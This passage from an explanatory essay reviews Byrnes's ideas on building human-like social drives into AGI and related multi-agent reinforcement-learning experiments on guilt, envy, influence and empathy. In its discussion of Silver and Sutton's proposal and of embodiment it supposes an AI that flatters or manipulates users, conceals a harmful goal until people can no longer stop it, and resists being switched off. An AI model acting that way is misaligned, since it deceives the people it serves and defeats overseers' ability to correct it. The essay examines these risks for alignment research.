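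He therefore prefers the desire-first route. Programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the AGI and understanding delightful, hoping that it would become proud of finding the truth and telling people about it. He explains his own scrupulous honesty the same way. His favourite plan is to build a truth-seeking, rather disagreeable AGI that studies the dangers of superintelligence and tells us our options. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the other plans are worse.

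The weakest part of this plan is the step from loving the truth to telling it to others. A card cheat hates being confused about who holds the aces, but he doesn't tell the other players what he knows. Byrnes thinks some kind of cross-talk between thoughts makes people enjoy sharing what excites them, but he is unsure how it works. His main evidence is his own temperament, which may be unusual. He also admits that nobody who understood algorithms but not humans would design honesty in such a roundabout way.

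### Should gut reactions keep changing?

An AGI's gut reactions, such as "this is dishonest", are learned predictions that make a thought feel good or bad. The choice between updating too much and too little also applies to these reactions, and Byrnes finds both options hard to accept.

Suppose people train the AGI to dislike dishonesty by labelling thousands of its statements as honest or misleading. Their labels will get worse as its work becomes harder to understand. They may mislabel 2% of its statements about burns but 40% of those about a new kind of physics. The AGI would then learn to dislike whatever sounds misleading to people, including true statements.

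If training stops, the AGI's gut reaction remains tied to the ways of communicating it knew during training. Years later, the AGI might explain things by putting people inside a detailed simulation. A simulation can mislead without containing a false sentence, so the old reaction might not occur. Finding the AGI's concept of pain and labelling it only once has the same problem.

Byrnes says he kept rejecting one plan because of the first problem and the next because of the second. He now thinks people face both problems too, so neither is a reason to give up. He tentatively prefers to keep updating, as people do, and to rely on the AGI's foresight to protect the values it considers important. One reader suggested that an AI should predict where a series of changes to itself would lead before accepting the first. It might then refuse a change that would eventually make it approve of torture.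 Both ideas require the AGI to have fairly good values already.

### Artificial agents with guilt and envy

Researchers have already given much simpler agents social rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made reinforcement learning agents dislike unequal rewards. With two agents, the formula is

u = r − α × (amount the other is ahead) − β × (amount the other is behind)

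where r is the agent's own reward. A high α makes the agent act as if it were envious, and a high β makes it act as if it felt guilty. The agents could see a running total of each other's rewards, with recent ones counting for more.

Five agents played each of two games. In Cleanup, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a river, which earned nothing. Ordinary agents did badly, but in groups where all five had a guilt drive, two agents regularly cleaned. In Harvest, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many, and a single agent with an envy drive could protect the supply by fining the others. Each fine reduced that agent's reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50.

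These motives are very different from caring about others. Suppose an envious agent with an α of 5 has 2 apples and the other has 10. Its utility is 2 − 5 × 8 = −38. Eating another apple raises its utility to 3 − 5 × 7 = −32. It does far better by fining the other agent, which leaves it with 1 and the other with −40, and raises its utility to 1. In the experiments, agents lost huge amounts of reward to fines, and in a separate test, envious ones destroyed a richer agent's apples for no gain. Guilt produced kinder behaviour, including giving away apples, but Hughes and colleagues note that guilty agents are easy to exploit.

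Programmers also have to decide how strong a guilt penalty should be, and they usually do it by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure the strength of guilt in people. They used data from 40 participants who had chosen between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes on a partner's behalf. They estimated how much worse participants felt about a partner's loss when they had caused it, and gave artificial agents a guilt penalty of that size. The agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for people and 10.1% for agents without the penalty.

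The estimated strength of guilt was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, so the data are consistent with any value from about −13 to 16 and don't show that the participants felt any guilt. Mehta and Shah also trained each kind of agent only once, so the close match may be luck.

### Rewarding influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues rewarded agents for changing what others did. An agent estimated how differently another would probably have acted if the first had done something else. The larger the difference, the larger the first agent's reward. Groups with this reward collected more apples in versions of the same two games. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could tell from its movements that there was an apple they couldn't see.

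The helpfulness was a side effect. Suppose an agent's action raises the chance that another agent turns left from 50% to 90%. With the measure that Jaques and colleagues used, the first agent earns a reward of about 0.37, whether it pointed out an apple or made a threat. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits. Jaques and colleagues accept that influence can be uncooperative. They tried to prevent this by rewarding influence only through messages, which the listener could ignore if they weren't useful. But people often act on messages that aren't in their interest, so an AGI with this reward might become very good at persuading us.

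### Sharing another agent's hunger

Yoshida and Man's experiment in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) is the closest of these to sympathy. Two agents needed food, but only one could reach it. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. An agent's energy was either high or low, and low energy caused discomfort. Some agents with food could see that their partner was hungry. For others, half of the partner's discomfort counted as their own.

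Agents that could only see their partner's hunger hardly ever shared. Agents that felt half of that hunger did share, and agents that could both see and feel it were more selective, passing food when their partner needed it. Low energy is about 2.9 worse than high energy. An agent with high energy that passes food to a hungry partner has a 10% chance of becoming hungry itself, an expected loss of 0.29. If it feels half of its partner's hunger, it gains half of 2.9, or about 1.5, in return; otherwise it gains nothing. This supports the view that understanding someone's need doesn't provide a motive to help.

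In these first experiments the agents read each other's energy directly, which no real agent can do. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent an outward expression that depended on its energy. The agent with food learned to work out its own energy from its expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in a version where the agent with food had to carry it.

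| What the agent had | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| A view of its partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| A share of its partner's discomfort | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

The averages in the last two rows varied widely between runs, and Yoshida and Man don't know why agents that couldn't read expressions did so well. Even the successful agents had only a small part of what we mean by caring. Their reward depended on what the partner's expression seemed to show, so a cleverer agent could have earned the same reward by changing the expression and leaving the partner hungry. The agents in the experiments had no way to deal with a hungry partner except to help it, so the experiments didn't test whether they would have looked away if they could.

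*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) extended this approach to groups. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then used the predictions to judge how well others were doing. In one game with five agents, three had to give up 1 unit of reward each to pull a lever so that the other two could leave through a door and gain 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best of the new agents reached the maximum total reward of 17, but the same three pulled the lever every time.

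Agents that want each other to do well may still divide work unfairly. In a river-cleaning game, the most productive group of agents knew each other's true rewards and wanted each other to do well, but the two that earned the least did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. Agents that estimated each other's rewards and disliked inequality shared the cleaning almost equally, but earned about 12% less as a group.

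These agents also act as if others shared their preferences. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, none of the groups gave those two more apples. An AGI that judged people by its own tastes could make worse mistakes, such as thinking Rosa was lucky to have a hospital room with fast internet and no visitors.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, the textbook author, want agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they suggest that a neural network could produce the agent's reward by combining measurements of the world. For a user who wanted to get fit, it might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would gradually adjust the network.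 The agent would try to optimize the measurements day to day, while the system as a whole aimed to satisfy the user.

They argue that a little feedback could correct a bad reward function before it did much damage. If an AI started to turn everything into paperclips, people would become concerned and the reward function would change. They accept that this doesn't guarantee success.

Byrnes replied the same year that the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. A reward based on satisfaction encourages the agent to flatter or manipulate the user, as Approval Reward can, but without producing the pride in unseen acts that he finds most hopeful. The fitness agent's reward would depend only on what it measured and what the user reported. If it could convince an unfit man that he was fit, his satisfaction would go up.

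Feedback would probably correct many ordinary mistakes, such as a fitness agent making someone run on a sore knee. But it works best while the agent can't fool the user or foresee the correction. An agent that could plan and had come to want paperclips would have a reason to avoid alarming people until they could no longer stop it.

### A body, a childhood and equals

Human drives developed in human bodies, and they produce decent adults after a long childhood among other people. Byrnes warns against assuming that the same drives would produce the same behaviour in an AGI.

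Having a body might matter because it helps us understand each other. Yoshida and Man's agents could recognise their partners' hunger only because hunger produced the same expression in both. An AGI in a data centre has no face, so it couldn't learn what Rosa's wince means from its own experience of wincing. It could learn this from video, as Byrnes proposes, but then programmers would have to attach the feeling to the right concept.

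Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, give the body a larger role. They argue that an agent that can be injured and die has to keep its future options open. Other agents can expand or reduce those options, so the agent benefits from keeping them alive and able to act. It may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

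Most of this argument is about dependence on others, which would no longer restrain an AGI that could do without us. A fear of death would also give an AGI a reason to resist being switched off. The idea that partners could become part of the self is more promising, but Christov-Moore and colleagues offer it as a theory to test and report no experiment.

Childhood would be hard to reproduce for an AGI that thinks much faster than people. If a child gets a smile or a scolding every ten minutes, the same gap would feel like nearly 17 hours to an AGI that thought 100 times faster. Developers could slow the AGI down, but an upbringing at human speed might take 15 years, and a competitor could skip it. Developers could instead show the AGI sped-up video, but the people in it wouldn't react to what the AGI did.

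The AGI's lack of equals may be the most serious difference. Our approval might matter as little to a superintelligence as the adoring four-year-old's did to Byrnes's son, because we could do little to help or harm it. Suppose the AGI regards Rosa as a friend and her pleasure with it rates 5. If its arousal is 0.8, her approval counts for 5 × 0.8 = 4. If she can no longer help or harm it and its arousal falls to 0.02, her approval counts for only 0.1. Programmers could avoid this by fixing its arousal at a high level whenever it deals with people, which evolution never did for us. But an AGI that badly wanted Rosa's approval would also have a stronger motive to manipulate her.

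Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who works on AI safety, once co-wrote an article that took a similar approach to human-like AGI, but now doubts that the approach is adequate. One reason is that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so the first AGIs probably won't have them. Another is that people with those instincts behave well only in particular societies, and an AGI wouldn't live in one. Herd points out that many people who took part in genocide and slavery had normal social drives. Some convinced themselves that their victims weren't fully human. Others knew better but feared for their families if they refused.

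An AGI would have no family for anyone to threaten, so some of these pressures wouldn't affect it. But it might also have no friends to tell it when it was going wrong. Byrnes argues that if people are capable of reaching a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be too, and if people aren't, we are doomed whatever we build. This is only partly reassuring, because people have always shared power with others who could object, and later generations could undo many of their mistakes. A single AGI with no rivals could make a mistake that nobody could reverse, even if its intentions were good.

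### Would developers include social drives?

Even a working design would help only if developers used it. Byrnes believes most groups now working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it is easy to avoid. He includes Sutton and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among them. He thinks such a group might just choose whatever reward function led to the most impressive publication. This is one critic's impression of his field, and there is no survey to check it against.

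He is more hopeful about how people would receive the idea. People understand what it means to give a machine something like human kindness, and he says he has won over even some who want AI to advance faster. Customers might also like a sympathetic machine. They might be less keen on one that kept telling them unwelcome truths, so developers could be tempted to include the desire for approval and leave out the pride in honesty.

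One careful developer wouldn't be enough. Byrnes expects many groups to build brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, because most of them publish their ideas and code. If ten groups each independently had an 80% chance of including social drives that worked, the chance that all ten would do so would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.
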